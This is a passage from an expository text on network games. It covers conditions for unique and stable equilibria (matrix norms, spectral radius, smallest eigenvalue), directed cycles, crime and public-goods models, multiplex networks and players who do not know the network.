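Parise and Ozdaglar show that the equilibrium is unique if either δ‖G‖₂ or δ‖G‖∞ is below 1. Both norms measure the overall size of the matrix G. ‖G‖₂ is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of GᵀG, and ‖G‖∞ is the largest row sum, or the greatest total influence on any one player.

Which norm gives the better limit depends on the network. If one leader influences n − 1 followers and nobody else has any influence, ‖G‖₂ is √(n − 1) and ‖G‖∞ is 1. Parise and Ozdaglar also consider complements in a four-player network with a trend-setter, who influences the others much more than anyone else does. There ‖G‖₂ is 1.7437, which guarantees uniqueness up to δ = 0.5735, and ‖G‖∞ is 1.2, which guarantees it up to δ = 0.8333.

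They attribute the lower limit to Ballester and colleagues, whose condition for directed networks instead uses the spectral radius, which never exceeds either norm. A weight of 1 on the trend-setter's influence and 0.1 on everyone else's reproduces both norms. With these weights, ρ(G) is 0.657 and the exact limit for complements is 1.52, almost twice the higher of the two norm limits.

The spectral radius also gives a less restrictive condition than either norm when the actions are substitutes or mixed. By the argument used for complements, I + M is a P-matrix if ρ(|M|) is below 1, where |M| is the matrix of absolute values. But the row sum requires less information. A survey that shows how strongly each player responds to others in total is enough, even if it does not record who responds to whom.

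The table compares the highest δ that each condition allows. "None" means that there is no upper limit.

| Network | Rosen, unweighted | ‖G‖₂ | ‖G‖∞ | ρ(G) | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend-setter, complements | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Trend-setter, substitutes | 1.17 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 1.52 | 2.19 |
| Leader with five followers, substitutes | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1 | none | none |
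| Directed three-player cycle, substitutes | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |

The exact limits for the trend-setter come from the first check, since this network meets both conditions for a change of units.

### A directed cycle of three players

Suppose player 1 responds only to player 3, player 2 only to player 1, and player 3 only to player 2, and that actions are substitutes of strength δ. The principal minors of I + δG are 1 for each single player, 1 for each pair, and 1 + δ³ for all three. They are positive for every δ, so the equilibrium is unique. If every player's target is 1, everyone plays 1/(1 + δ).

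In a directed cycle of three players, if player 1 does more, player 2 does less, player 3 does more, and player 1 then wants to do less. The change returns with its sign reversed, so it cannot sustain a second equilibrium. The same holds in any cycle with an odd number of players. In a cycle of four, the change returns with its original sign, the determinant is 1 − δ⁴, and multiple equilibria become possible at δ = 1.

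A unique equilibrium was always stable on a symmetric network, but here it can be unstable. The eigenvalues of G are 1 and the complex pair −½ ± 0.87i. Under continuous adjustment, a disturbance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ dies out only if the real part of 1 + δλ is positive. For the complex pair, this real part is 1 − δ/2, so the equilibrium is stable below δ = 2 and unstable above it.

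At δ = 3, everyone plays 0.25 in equilibrium. A small disturbance travels round the cycle of players about once every 2.4 units of time and grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time. It stops growing when players' actions reach zero, the lowest level allowed, but play never settles unless all three players start with the same action. Players adjust in the right direction, but each adjustment takes time to travel round the cycle and is no longer appropriate when it arrives.

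Unequal targets can break the cycle. At δ = 3, if player 1's target is 4 and the others' targets are 1, the equilibrium is (1, 0, 1). Player 2 is strictly inactive, so the only remaining influence is that of player 3 on player 1, and the equilibrium is stable.

If all players revise at once, stability again requires each multiplier −δλ to be smaller than 1 in absolute value. All three eigenvalues have absolute value 1, so δ must be below 1. Between δ = 1 and δ = 2, the equilibrium is still stable if players move only a small enough part of the way to their best replies in each round. At δ = 1.5, for example, they must move less than about 29 per cent of the way.

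### Taking turns on directed networks

On symmetric networks, taking turns is stable for the same values of δ as continuous adjustment, but on directed networks the two can differ. Bayer and colleagues start the three-player cycle at (1, 0, 0) with δ = 1 and let players revise in the order 3, 1, 2:

| Player revising | Actions afterwards |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1 |
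| 3 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0 |

After six revisions, play is back where it began. Changing the order of revision would not make play converge, because a player responds to 0 with 1 and to 1 with 0, and the only equilibrium has everyone at 0.5. When δ is below 1, each reviser in this order ends up δ times as far from the equilibrium action as the previous reviser, so play converges. Continuous adjustment, by contrast, is stable up to δ = 2.

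In their second example, a parasite harms a host, which does more to make up for the damage, while the host's activity lets the parasite do less. Both have a target of 1, the host's best reply is 1 + 2x_2, and the parasite's is 1 − 0.5x_1. The only equilibrium is (1.5, 0.25). If play starts at (1, 0) and the parasite moves first, the parasite chooses 0.5, the host 2, the parasite 0 and the host 1, and the sequence repeats. Here too, continuous adjustment does better, because the eigenvalues of M for such a pair have zero real part. A small disturbance therefore shrinks at the same rate as if the two players did not interact, however strong the link is. Taking turns leads back to the equilibrium only if the product of the two strengths is below 1, and in this example it is 1.

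Parise and Ozdaglar prove that continuous adjustment converges from any starting point if the game satisfies Rosen's unweighted condition. To see why when the floor does not bind, let d be the list of gaps between best replies and current actions. The gaps change at the rate −(I + M)d, so half the sum of their squares changes at the rate −dᵀ(I + M)d, which is negative under Rosen's condition. The result does not extend to play in rounds. In one of their examples, each of four players responds to all the others. For each unit that another player adds, three players cut back by 0.5 and the fourth increases its action by 1.5. The game satisfies Rosen's condition, but play oscillates whether the players take turns or revise simultaneously.

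Bayer and colleagues identify two classes of directed networks on which play converges when players take turns. If a change of units makes M symmetric, and the game has finitely many equilibria, play converges to one of them as long as no player waits longer than some fixed number of revisions for a turn. If ρ(|M|) is below 1, play converges to the unique equilibrium in any order that gives every player infinitely many turns, even if players move only part of the way to their best replies. But overshooting can prevent convergence. In the three-player cycle at δ = 0.9, a player whose best reply is 0.1 might move from 1 to 0. This brings the player closer to the best reply, but if every player overshoots in this way, play repeats the six steps in the table.

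The second class includes every network without directed cycles, because ρ(|M|) is then zero. Bayer and colleagues give the example of cities along a river, where each city's spending on cleaning up industrial waste benefits only the cities downstream. With three cities, targets of 1 and δ = 0.8, the first city spends 1, the second 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the third 1 − 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.04. Once the cities have revised their spending in order from upstream to downstream, no city wants to change, and the equilibrium is stable for every value of δ.

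### Why mixed signs need a different argument

When a game mixes complements with substitutes, some entries of the matrix are negative and the Perron–Frobenius theorem no longer applies. Bramoullé and colleagues point out that results derived from the theorem may also fail, such as the rule that adding links never lowers the largest eigenvalue.

In a triangle where every link has the same strength δ, the equilibrium is unique for every list of targets up to δ = 1 if all three links are substitutes. Changing one link to complements lowers this limit to 0.5, changing a second raises it back to 1, and changing the third lowers it to 0.5 again.

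With one complementary link, say between players 1 and 3, all three links reinforce a pattern in which players 1 and 3 move up together and player 2 moves down. With two complementary links, no pattern is reinforced by all three. Suppose player 1 has a complementary link to each of the others. Those links reinforce a pattern in which players 2 and 3 both move with player 1, but the substitute link between players 2 and 3 reinforces only movements in opposite directions.

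For a symmetric M with mixed signs, the condition is still λ_min(M) > −1, and it guarantees that an equilibrium exists even without a cap on actions. The condition ρ(|M|) < 1 is also sufficient, but it does not depend on the signs, so for all four triangles it holds only when δ < 0.5.

### Crime among friends and rivals

Bramoullé and colleagues apply the test to a model of crime in which friends encourage each other but everyone competes for the same victims or territory. A person who commits x_i crimes earns

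x_i(1 − α Σ_j x_j) − c x_i(1 − φ Σ_j g_ij x_j)

where the first sum includes x_i itself. The parameter α measures competition, c is the cost of crime, which a harsher punishment raises, and φ is the amount by which friends' crime reduces that cost. Setting the derivative to zero gives a target of (1 − c)/(2α) and an interaction matrix H with entries

h_ij = ½(1 − (cφ/α)g_ij)

The article also writes H in matrix form but leaves out the factor ½ on the friendship term. Its numerical results follow from the formula for h_ij. Because c is below 1 and φ is at most α, every h_ij is positive. Competition therefore outweighs encouragement even between friends, so the game is one of substitutes, and links are weaker between friends than between strangers.

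In their example, six people form two separate groups of three friends, with α = 1 and φ = 0.6. The lowest eigenvalue is −(0.5 + 0.6c), and it corresponds to a pattern in which one group commits more crime and the other less. The game fails the test once c exceeds 0.833.

| | c = 0.75 | c = 0.875, both groups active | c = 0.875, one group active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
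| Weight between friends | 0.275 | 0.2375 | 0.2375 |
| Weight between strangers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| \|λ_min\| among active players | 0.95 | 1.025 | 0.2375 |
| Crime per active person | 0.041 | 0.021 | 0.042 |
| Total crime | 0.246 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Stable | yes | no | yes |

At c = 0.75, the only equilibrium has all six people committing the same amount of crime. At c = 0.875, an equilibrium with equal amounts still exists but is unstable. In the stable equilibria, one group commits all the crime. Its three members reduce the best reply of each person in the other group by 0.5 × 3 × 0.0424 = 0.0636, slightly more than the target of 0.0625, so the other group commits none. The two groups are identical, and either can be the active one.

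A higher cost makes crime less attractive, but it also makes friends' help more valuable, which increases the difference between friends and strangers. Bramoullé and colleagues conclude that harsher punishment can halve total crime while gang members commit more than before. The increase is small, from 0.041 to 0.042, and depends on how far the cost rises. Starting from c = 0.75, they commit more crime only if the new cost is between 0.833 and about 0.879. At c = 0.9, they commit 0.034 each.

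New friendships between the groups have the opposite effect to distant links between innovating firms, because a friendship weakens the substitution between two people. Suppose each person gains one friend in the other group at c = 0.875, which turns the friendship network into the prism. The magnitude of the lowest eigenvalue falls from 1.025 to 0.76, and the equilibrium is unique again. Each of the six people now commits 0.023 units of crime. The gang disappears, but total crime rises from 0.127 to 0.138.

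## Curved best replies and several activities

When best replies are curved, a player may respond strongly to the first unit of a neighbour's action and weakly to the tenth, so no single δ describes the game. Parise and Ozdaglar replace it with two numbers taken from the payoffs. Write z_i = Σ_j g_ij x_j for the neighbours' total action as player i experiences it. The first number, κ₁, is the least own curvature: the smallest value of −∂²U_i/∂x_i² over all players and all permitted actions. The second, κ₂, is the greatest cross-effect: the largest absolute value of ∂²U_i/∂x_i∂z_i. Parise and Ozdaglar's tests all have the form

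κ₁ > κ₂ × (a measure of the network)

In the quadratic game κ₁ is 1 and κ₂ is δ, and the tests reduce to the linear ones.

The slope of a best reply is the cross-effect divided by the own curvature at the same point, so κ₂/κ₁ is an upper limit on every slope. This limit can be much higher than the steepest slope, because κ₁ and κ₂ may come from different points. Suppose two firms sell identical products, each makes between 0 and 1 units, the price is 5 minus the square of total output, and a firm's cost is half the square of its own output. If a firm makes x and its rival makes z, the own curvature is 1 + 6x + 4z and the cross-effect is 4x + 2z. The curvature is lowest when both firms make nothing, which gives κ₁ = 1, and the cross-effect is highest when both make 1, which gives κ₂ = 6. The ratio is therefore 6, but the slope is always below 2/3. With one action per player, it is better to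 use the steepest slope directly.

### Equilibrium as a variational inequality

The potential function turned the search for equilibria into a maximisation problem, but it needs a symmetric game. A variational inequality does a similar job without symmetry. Let F_i(x) = −∂U_i/∂x_i, the payoff that player i loses at the margin by doing slightly more. A list of actions x* solves the variational inequality if

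Σ_i F_i(x*)(x_i − x_i*) ≥ 0 for every permitted list x

Since players choose independently, the inequality requires that no player gains at the margin by moving in a permitted direction. If each payoff is concave in the player's own action, the solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria. In a game with a potential function φ, F is the gradient of −φ, and the inequality is the first-order condition for maximising φ.

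Uniqueness then depends on how F changes between two lists x and y. F is strongly monotone if, for some positive α,

Σ_i (F_i(x) − F_i(y))(x_i − y_i) ≥ α Σ_i (x_i − y_i)²

If x and y are both equilibria, adding their variational inequalities shows that the left-hand side of the strong monotonicity inequality is zero or negative, so x = y. The uniform P-function condition is weaker because it requires only the largest of the products on the left, rather than their sum, to be at least some positive η times the sum of squares. In linear games, strong monotonicity is Rosen's unweighted condition, and the uniform P-function condition is the P-matrix condition.

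Uniformity matters because a fixed η rules out games with no equilibrium, such as one where a single player has payoff 1 − e^(−x). In that game F(x) = −e^(−x), which rises with x, so there is at most one equilibrium. But none exists, because a higher x always raises the payoff.

Strong monotonicity gives a unique equilibrium for any closed convex set of permitted actions, including one where a player divides a budget between activities. The P-function property does so only if the limits on each action don't depend on the other actions. Parise and Ozdaglar match their tests to these properties as follows.

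| Test | Games covered | Property of F | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ₁ > κ₂‖G‖₂ | all | strongly monotone | converges from anywhere, continuously or in rounds |
| κ₁ > κ₂‖G‖∞ | all | uniform P-function, taking each player's actions as a block | the same |
| κ₁ > κ₂\|λ_min(G)\| | substitutes on symmetric networks, same cross-effect for all players | strongly monotone | continuous adjustment converges from anywhere if payoffs are quadratic in own actions |
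| κ₁ > κ₂\|λ_min(G)\| | substitutes on symmetric networks, one action each, unequal cross-effects | uniform P-function | continuous adjustment returns after small disturbances, if nobody is on the verge of acting |

### Public goods when demand is curved

Allouch (2015), in *On the private provision of public goods on networks*, studies households that divide their income between private consumption and a local public good. A household with income w_i whose neighbours provide z_i behaves as if it had w_i + z_i to spend. Let γ_i(w_i + z_i) be the amount of the public good it would then like to enjoy. It contributes whatever the neighbours don't supply:

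x_i = max(0, γ_i(w_i + z_i) − z_i)

For each extra unit from the neighbours, a contributing household cuts back by 1 − γ_i′, where the slope γ_i′ is the share of an extra unit of resources that it devotes to the public good. This share may change with income. Allouch's condition, which he calls network normality, is

1 + 1/λ_min(G) < γ_i′ < 1

at every level of resources. The right-hand side means that richer households also buy more private goods. The left-hand side is the smallest-eigenvalue test, since it says that 1 − γ_i′ is below 1/|λ_min(G)|. Under this condition there is exactly one equilibrium.

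A short proof covers every game of substitutes with one action per player on a symmetric network. Suppose no best reply ever rises with z_i, and none falls by more than s per unit. Let w be the difference between two equilibria. The neighbours' totals differ by Gw. For each player, w_i is either zero or opposite in sign to (Gw)_i, and is at most s times as large. So w_i(Gw)_i is at most −w_i²/s, and adding up gives

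wᵀGw ≤ −(1/s) Σ w_i²

But wᵀGw is at least λ_min(G) Σ w_i². If s|λ_min(G)| is below 1, both can hold only when w is zero. The argument still holds with floors and caps, because they only flatten best replies. No player ever does more than they would if their neighbours did nothing, so an equilibrium exists by Brouwer's theorem.

How demanding the condition is depends on the network.

| Network | λ_min(G) | Share of extra resources going to the public good must exceed |
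|---|---|---|
| Complete, any size | −1 | 0 |
| Star, four players | −1.73 | 0.42 |
| Prism | −2 | 0.50 |
| Complete bipartite, six players | −3 | 0.67 |
| Star with 200 leaves | −14.1 | 0.93 |

In the complete network, where everyone benefits from every contribution, the equilibrium is unique if both goods are normal, meaning that richer households want more of each. This is the classic result of Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, which Allouch recovers as a special case. The condition at the other end of the table is harder to meet, because few households would spend 93 per cent of an extra pound on a public good. Allouch calls the narrow range of permitted shares the main limitation of his analysis. He identifies one family of networks where a share above one half is always enough. Each player in these networks represents a link of some other network, and two players are neighbours if their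 links share an endpoint. Every player therefore belongs to at most two cliques, so λ_min(G) is at least −2.

Allouch wants a unique equilibrium in order to study what happens when a government moves income between households. In a complete network, small transfers among contributors don't affect consumption, because each household adjusts its contribution by exactly the amount it gains or loses. In general, he finds that a small transfer leaves everyone's consumption unchanged if and only if it involves only contributors and sums to zero within each household's neighbourhood, counting the household itself. If t is the list of transfers, the second condition is t + Gt = 0, which makes t an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue −1. Neither the prism nor the six-player complete bipartite network has this eigenvalue, so every redistribution on these networks changes somebody's consumption.

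### Players who respond with different strengths

Melo (2018), in *A Variational Approach to Network Games*, uses neither quadratic payoffs nor a potential function. For substitutes, he relates uniqueness to the smallest eigenvalue, together with a lower limit on own curvature and an upper limit on cross-effects. He also lets the weight θ_i differ across players, as in the best reply max(0, 1 − θ_i Σ_j g_ij x_j). According to Parise and Ozdaglar, Melo's argument relies on strong monotonicity, and they show with a counterexample that the smallest-eigenvalue condition does not guarantee it.

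The counterexample is the earlier complete network of ten players, with strengths of 0.1 for nine of them and 0.9 for the tenth. Here κ₁ is 1, κ₂ is 0.9 and |λ_min(G)| is 1, so the game passes. Now compare two lists of actions, where in the first each of the nine does one unit more than in the second and the tenth does four units less. For each of the nine, the product (F_i(x) − F_i(y))(x_i − y_i) is

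1 × (1 + 0.1 × (8 − 4)) = 1.4

and for the tenth it is

−4 × (−4 + 0.9 × 9) = −16.4

The sum is 12.6 − 16.4 = −3.8, so F is not even weakly monotone. But nine of the ten products are positive, and the definition of a P-function requires only one positive product.

The equilibrium is therefore still unique, since the proof above requires only that no player's slope is steeper than 1/|λ_min(G)|, not that the slopes are equal. With linear best replies, play also still converges to the equilibrium from any starting point, because a change of units makes the weights symmetric and continuous adjustment does not depend on units. With curved best replies, the weights vary from point to point, and one change of units may not make them all symmetric. For that case, Parise and Ozdaglar prove that the equilibrium is stable, but not that play reaches it from any starting point. When players have several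 activities and the weights are unequal, Parise and Ozdaglar leave open even whether the smallest-eigenvalue condition guarantees uniqueness.

### Best replies that rise and then fall

In a race, a competitor may work harder as a rival catches up and then lose heart if the rival pulls ahead. Parise and Ozdaglar model this with the best reply

x_i = min(b, a + γz_i(b − z_i))

where a is the lowest effort, b the highest, and each player's link weights sum to 1. The best reply rises until the neighbours' average effort reaches b/2 and falls after that, so the game has neither complements nor substitutes throughout. The smallest-eigenvalue test is not available, because it needs slopes of one sign. The steepest slope is γb, at z_i = b, and κ₁ is 1. The row-sum test therefore guarantees a unique equilibrium for γ < 1/b.

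For two players with a = 1 and b = 5, this limit is 0.2, but the equilibrium remains unique up to γ = 0.4866.

| γ | Equal efforts | Slope of best reply there | Unequal efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 0.11 | none |
| 0.4 | 3.27 | −0.61 | none |
| 0.5 | 3.56 | −1.06 | 4 and 3 |
| 0.6 | 3.77 | −1.53 | 4.62 and 2.04 |
| 1 | 4.24 | −3.47 | 5 and 1 |

At γ = 0.2 the players encourage each other slightly, and at 0.4 they discourage each other. New equilibria appear when the slope at the equal-effort equilibrium falls below −1, the threshold for two linked players whose actions are substitutes. Below −1, equal effort is unstable and the unequal equilibria are stable. The general test stops at 0.2 because it accounts for the slope at z_i = 5, which is far from equilibrium.

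The slopes also explain why total effort in the stable equilibria rises with γ to 7.06 and then falls to 6 at γ = 1. At γ = 0.6 the leader faces an effort of 2.04, on the rising part of the best reply, while the laggard faces 4.62, on the falling part. If the laggard does more, the leader does more too, and the laggard then reverses part of its increase. In games of pure complements, the highest equilibrium total only rises as the interaction strengthens, and in games of substitutes with equal targets it never rises.

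### Two activities per player

Pupils may choose how much to study and how much crime to commit, and both choices can depend on their friends. Let player i choose x_A and x_B, and let z_A and z_B be the neighbours' totals. The version with complements within each activity has the payoff

x̄_A x_A − ½x_A² + δx_A z_A + x̄_B x_B − ½x_B² + δx_B z_B − βx_A x_B

The new parameter β, between −1 and 1, measures how a player's own activities affect each other. It is positive if one activity hinders the other, as with crime and education, and negative if they complement each other, as with crime and drug use.

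To see what β does, take the first-order conditions for both activities, then add them and subtract them. With s = x_A + x_B and d = x_A − x_B, they become

(1 + β)s_i = x̄_A + x̄_B + δ Σ_j g_ij s_j

(1 − β)d_i = x̄_A − x̄_B + δ Σ_j g_ij d_j

As long as both activities are positive, the game separates into two games with one action each. Their interaction strengths are δ/(1 + β) and δ/(1 − β), and the larger is δ/(1 − |β|). In terms of the general test, κ₁ is 1 − |β|, the smaller eigenvalue of a player's own table of second derivatives, and κ₂ is δ. On a symmetric network, uniqueness is guaranteed when

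| | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| One activity | λ_max(G) < 1/δ | \|λ_min(G)\| < 1/δ |
| Two activities | λ_max(G) < (1 − \|β\|)/δ | \|λ_min(G)\| < (1 − \|β\|)/δ |

Parise and Ozdaglar credit the two-activity condition for complements to a 2018 model by Chen and colleagues and add the one for substitutes.

On the prism with complements, all targets equal to 1 and β = 0.4, adding the second activity lowers the limit on δ from 0.33 to 0.2. At δ = 0.25, a game with crime alone would have one equilibrium, with everyone at 4. With both activities there are at least three: everyone plays 1/(1.4 − 0.75) = 1.54 in each activity, everyone plays 4 in crime and nothing in education, or the reverse. When everyone plays 4 in crime, a pupil's marginal payoff from starting to study is 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.6, so nobody studies. The equilibrium with both activities is unstable because the difference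 between the activities has an interaction strength of 0.25/0.6 = 0.42, above the prism's limit of 0.33, so a class that leans slightly towards crime keeps moving in that direction.

If β is −0.4 instead, doing more of one activity makes a player want to do more of the other. The limit is again 0.2, but beyond it there is no equilibrium unless the actions have an upper bound.

Under substitutes, the two sides of a network can specialise in different activities when δ exceeds the tighter limit. In the six-player complete bipartite network with β = 0.4, the limit falls from 0.33 to 0.2. At δ = 0.25, one side can play 1 in activity A and 0 in B while the other does the opposite. Each player's marginal payoff from taking up the second activity would be 1 − 0.75 − 0.4 = −0.15.

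Neighbours' activity in A may also affect a player's return to B, with some strength μ. In that case, |δ| + |μ| replaces δ, and the smallest-eigenvalue version requires |μ| < |δ|. All these conditions give strong monotonicity, so they still apply if study and crime must share the same 24 hours.

### Players in several networks at once

A firm's spending on security may protect its partners in both a communications network and an energy network. *United We Fall* calls this a multiplex game: each player has one action, but it counts in two networks. If M₁ and M₂ are the interaction matrices of the layers and θ is the weight of the first, the game as a whole has the matrix

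M = θM₁ + (1 − θ)M₂

For symmetric layers, the eigenvalues of the parts limit those of the whole:

θλ_min(M₁) + (1 − θ)λ_min(M₂) ≤ λ_min(M) ≤ θλ_max(M₁) + (1 − θ)λ_min(M₂)

These are two of Weyl's inequalities. The left-hand one holds because no pattern of changes can be worse in a layer than that layer's worst pattern. The right-hand one holds because the first layer can dampen the second layer's worst pattern by no more than the most it dampens any pattern. Swapping the layers gives another upper limit.

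Uniqueness requires λ_min(M) > −1. By the left-hand inequality, if both layers pass, so does the whole. By the right-hand one, the whole fails if

(1 − θ)|λ_min(M₂)| ≥ 1 + θλ_max(M₁)

Here the largest eigenvalue becomes relevant to a game of substitutes. *United We Fall* interprets it as the first layer's capacity to dampen fluctuations in the second.

The limits can be far from the actual value, because each layer has its own worst pattern. Suppose the prism and the six-player complete bipartite network each have half the weight, and both have substitutes of strength δ. Alone, the prism has a unique equilibrium for every list of targets up to δ = 0.5, and the bipartite network up to 0.33. The combined network has one up to δ = 1, because the links inside the prism's triangles dampen the pattern in which one side's actions rise as the other's fall. The left-hand inequality guarantees uniqueness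 only up to 0.4.

The crime model with friends and general competition also has this structure. One layer is competition between all pairs, with strength 0.5, and the other is friendship, a layer of complements with strength 0.3c at the parameters used before. Melo splits games with mixed signs in the same way, combining the smallest eigenvalue of the substitutes with the largest eigenvalue of the complements. For two separate groups of three friends, the left-hand inequality gives −0.5 − 0.3c × 2, which is the exact value. When the friendships form the prism and c = 0.875, it gives −1.29, but the true value is −0.76. The two differ because friendship in the prism most strongly reinforces everybody moving together, which competition counteracts.

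*United We Fall* offers another sufficient condition, for the case where the first layer passes:

λ_max(M₂) < θ(1 + λ_min(M₁))/(1 − θ) − 1

When the second layer contains complements, the published condition can hold even though no equilibrium exists. Suppose the first layer is empty, θ = 0.6, and the second layer links eleven players to one another with complements of strength 0.4. Then λ_max(M₂) is 0.4, below the limit of 0.5. But in the combined game each player has ten neighbours and complements of strength 0.16. The product of strength and spectral radius is 0.16 × 10 = 1.6, so with positive targets there is no equilibrium. The proof uses the largest eigenvalue of I + M₂ where it needs the largest absolute value of the eigenvalues. The left-hand Weyl inequality avoids this problem and is never stricter than the published condition where that condition is valid.

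When layers are directed, a unique equilibrium in each layer does not guarantee a unique equilibrium after averaging. In a two-player example, player 1 responds to player 2 with strength 4 in the first layer, and player 2 responds with strength 0.2. In the second layer, player 2 responds with strength 1 and player 1 does not respond. Each layer has a unique equilibrium because the product of the two strengths is below 1. Averaging the layers gives strengths of 2 and 0.6, whose product is 1.2. With targets of 1 and 0.5, the averaged game has two equilibria, (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). The averaged game is guaranteed a unique equilibrium if, in each layer, the total influence on every player is below 1.

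*United We Fall* also applies the model to data from students in Copenhagen, with calls and text messages as one layer and Facebook friendships as the other. In 600 sampled groups of 30 students, the determinant of I + M could be negative when the Facebook layer had the greater influence. A negative determinant rules out a guarantee of uniqueness. A positive determinant is only one requirement for a P-matrix, so the other groups may also fail the P-matrix condition.

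In a multilayer game, players choose a separate action in each layer, and the layers can influence each other. The interaction matrix has the within-layer effects M₁ and M₂ as its diagonal blocks and the cross-layer effects M₁₂ and M₂₁ as its off-diagonal blocks. If either layer fails the condition on its own, the whole game fails too, because the targets in the other layer can be set so low that nobody acts there, which leaves only the failing layer active. If influence runs only from one layer to the other, the whole game meets the condition exactly when both layers do, however strong that influence is.

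When influence runs both ways and the whole matrix is symmetric, the game passes if

‖M₁₂‖₂ < 1 + λ_min(M_l) for both layers l

In the two-activity model, for example, the layers are the activities, and the only cross-layer effect is β, between each player's own two actions, so ‖M₁₂‖₂ = |β|. For substitutes the condition becomes |β| < 1 − δ|λ_min(G)|, which is the threshold in the table above.

Blocks can also simplify the check when each player has only one action. *Games on Networks with Community Structure*, by Jin, Khalili and Liu, considers communities without internal links, such as internet providers, software vendors and customers. It measures the influence of one community on another by the largest norm of the corresponding block of slopes, and collects these numbers in a matrix with one row per community. The equilibrium is unique if the spectral radius of this matrix is below 1.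 For a market with 500 buyers and 500 sellers, the check uses a 2 × 2 matrix instead of a 1000 × 1000 one.

When there are two communities and everyone has the same slope δ, Jin and colleagues' test gives the exact limit, which is 3δ < 1 for the six-player complete bipartite network. With three communities of two, where each player is linked to all four players outside their own community, the test requires δ < 0.25. The true limit under substitutes is 0.5, and the test is stricter because it uses norms, which ignore whether influence is positive or negative.

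## Players who do not know the whole network

Players who know only their own number of links cannot work out what each neighbour will do, as they could if they knew the full matrix of links, so they have to choose against an average neighbour. Two players with the same number of links then face the same problem, so an equilibrium is a rule that gives one action for each number of links, rather than a list of n actions.

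*Network Games* (2006), by Galeotti, Goyal, Jackson, Vega-Redondo and Yariv, builds a general theory on this assumption. It is separate from Galeotti and Goyal's later work with Golub on targeted policy. Its examples are choices people make before they know whom they will meet. A student planning a career in diplomacy decides how many languages to learn, and a researcher picks software that future co-authors may or may not use. Both can guess how many contacts they will have, but not who those contacts will be.

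### An example with two kinds of player

Suppose half the players have one link and half have three, all targets are 1, and the best replies are linear. Players with three links hold three quarters of all link ends, so a neighbour has three links with probability ¾. Assume that this probability is the same for everyone, and write m for the action a player expects from a neighbour. Under complements, a player with k links plays 1 + δkm. Averaging over the two kinds of neighbour gives

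m = 1 + 2.5δm

where 2.5 is the average number of links a neighbour has. At δ = 0.2, m is 2, so players with one link play 1.4 and players with three play 2.2. Under substitutes m is 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67, and the actions are 0.87 and 0.60.

The players are averaging over possible networks with these numbers of links, such as the following two. In the first, three players form a triangle, and each is also linked to one player who has no other links. The second consists of a clique of four and two separate pairs. The table gives the equilibrium actions at δ = 0.2.

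| | One link | Three links |
|---|---|---|
| Complements, network unknown | 1.40 | 2.20 |
| Complements, triangle with followers | 1.43 | 2.14 |
| Complements, clique and pairs | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Substitutes, network unknown | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Substitutes, triangle with followers | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Substitutes, clique and pairs | 0.83 | 0.63 |

The differences are small because the interaction is weak. When it is stronger, at δ = 0.8 with substitutes, the triangle with followers has seven equilibria, three of them stable. In each stable equilibrium, one member of the triangle and its follower play 0.56 each, the other two members play 0, and their followers play 1. If players know only their own number of links, there is one equilibrium, in which players with one link play 0.73 and players with three play 0.20.

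Ignorance removes the other equilibria because a seesaw needs players to know which side they are on. Under substitutes, m must satisfy

m = ¼ max(0, 1 − δm) + ¾ max(0, 1 − 3δm)

The right-hand side falls as m rises, so there is exactly one solution for every δ. But with complements and no cap on actions, the example has no equilibrium once 2.5δ reaches 1.

### When action rises or falls with the number of links

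The general model of Galeotti and colleagues allows curved payoffs and yes-or-no choices. Actions lie between 0 and 1, and a player's payoff depends on their own action, their number of links and their neighbours' actions, but not on which neighbour does what. Before players learn how many links they have, they all hold the same beliefs about the network. A symmetric equilibrium, in which players with the same number of links use the same strategy, always exists, though players may have to randomise.

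The actions are ordered when two conditions hold. The first, which the paper calls Property A, is that adding a neighbour who plays 0 does not change a player's payoff. This is true when players respond to the sum of their neighbours' actions, but not when they respond to the average. The second condition concerns how many links players expect their neighbours to have. Players with more links must expect at least as many as players with fewer links do under complements, and no more than they do under substitutes. The paper calls these patterns positive and negative neighbour affiliation, and both hold when neighbours' numbers of links are independent.

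Under these conditions there is an equilibrium in which action never falls with the number of links if actions are complements, and never rises if they are substitutes. If neighbours' numbers of links are independent and the complementarity or substitutability is strict, every symmetric equilibrium has this pattern. With independence, a player with k + 1 links expects the same behaviour from k of their neighbours as a player with k links expects from all of theirs. An extra neighbour who plays 0 leaves the player's incentive to act unchanged, while one who plays more than 0 raises it if actions are complements and lowers it if they are substitutes.

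The condition on neighbours matters because one very active neighbour can outweigh two moderately active ones. Suppose that nearly everyone has 15 links to others with 15 links, actions are complements and δ = 0.05. These players play 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4. A few players have one link, to someone with 15, and play 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.2. A few others have two links, but only to one another, and play 1/(1 − 0.1) = 1.11, which is less than the players with one link. Galeotti and colleagues give an example with the same structure.

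Correlation between neighbours' numbers of links can also leave open whether players with more links choose higher actions. Suppose players choose 0 or 1, and choosing 1 pays off whenever at least one neighbour chooses 1. If players are linked only to others with the same number of links, each such group coordinates separately, so any assignment of 0s and 1s to the groups is an equilibrium.

Real networks differ in whether well-connected members tend to link to each other. Galeotti and colleagues cite evidence that well-connected scientists tend to write papers with other well-connected scientists, and that film actors show the same pattern. On the internet, well-connected routers tend to be linked to poorly connected ones. The result for complements therefore suits the choice of software among co-authors better than a choice among routers, while the result for substitutes suits the routers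 better.

If players benefit from their neighbours' actions and the same conditions hold, players with more links do at least as well as players with fewer, whether actions are complements or substitutes. In a public goods game, for example, better-connected players contribute less and gain more. When players know the whole network, those with more links can do worse. In a star where the centre buys the book and everyone else borrows it, the centre has the most links and the lowest payoff.

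### Adding links when nobody sees them

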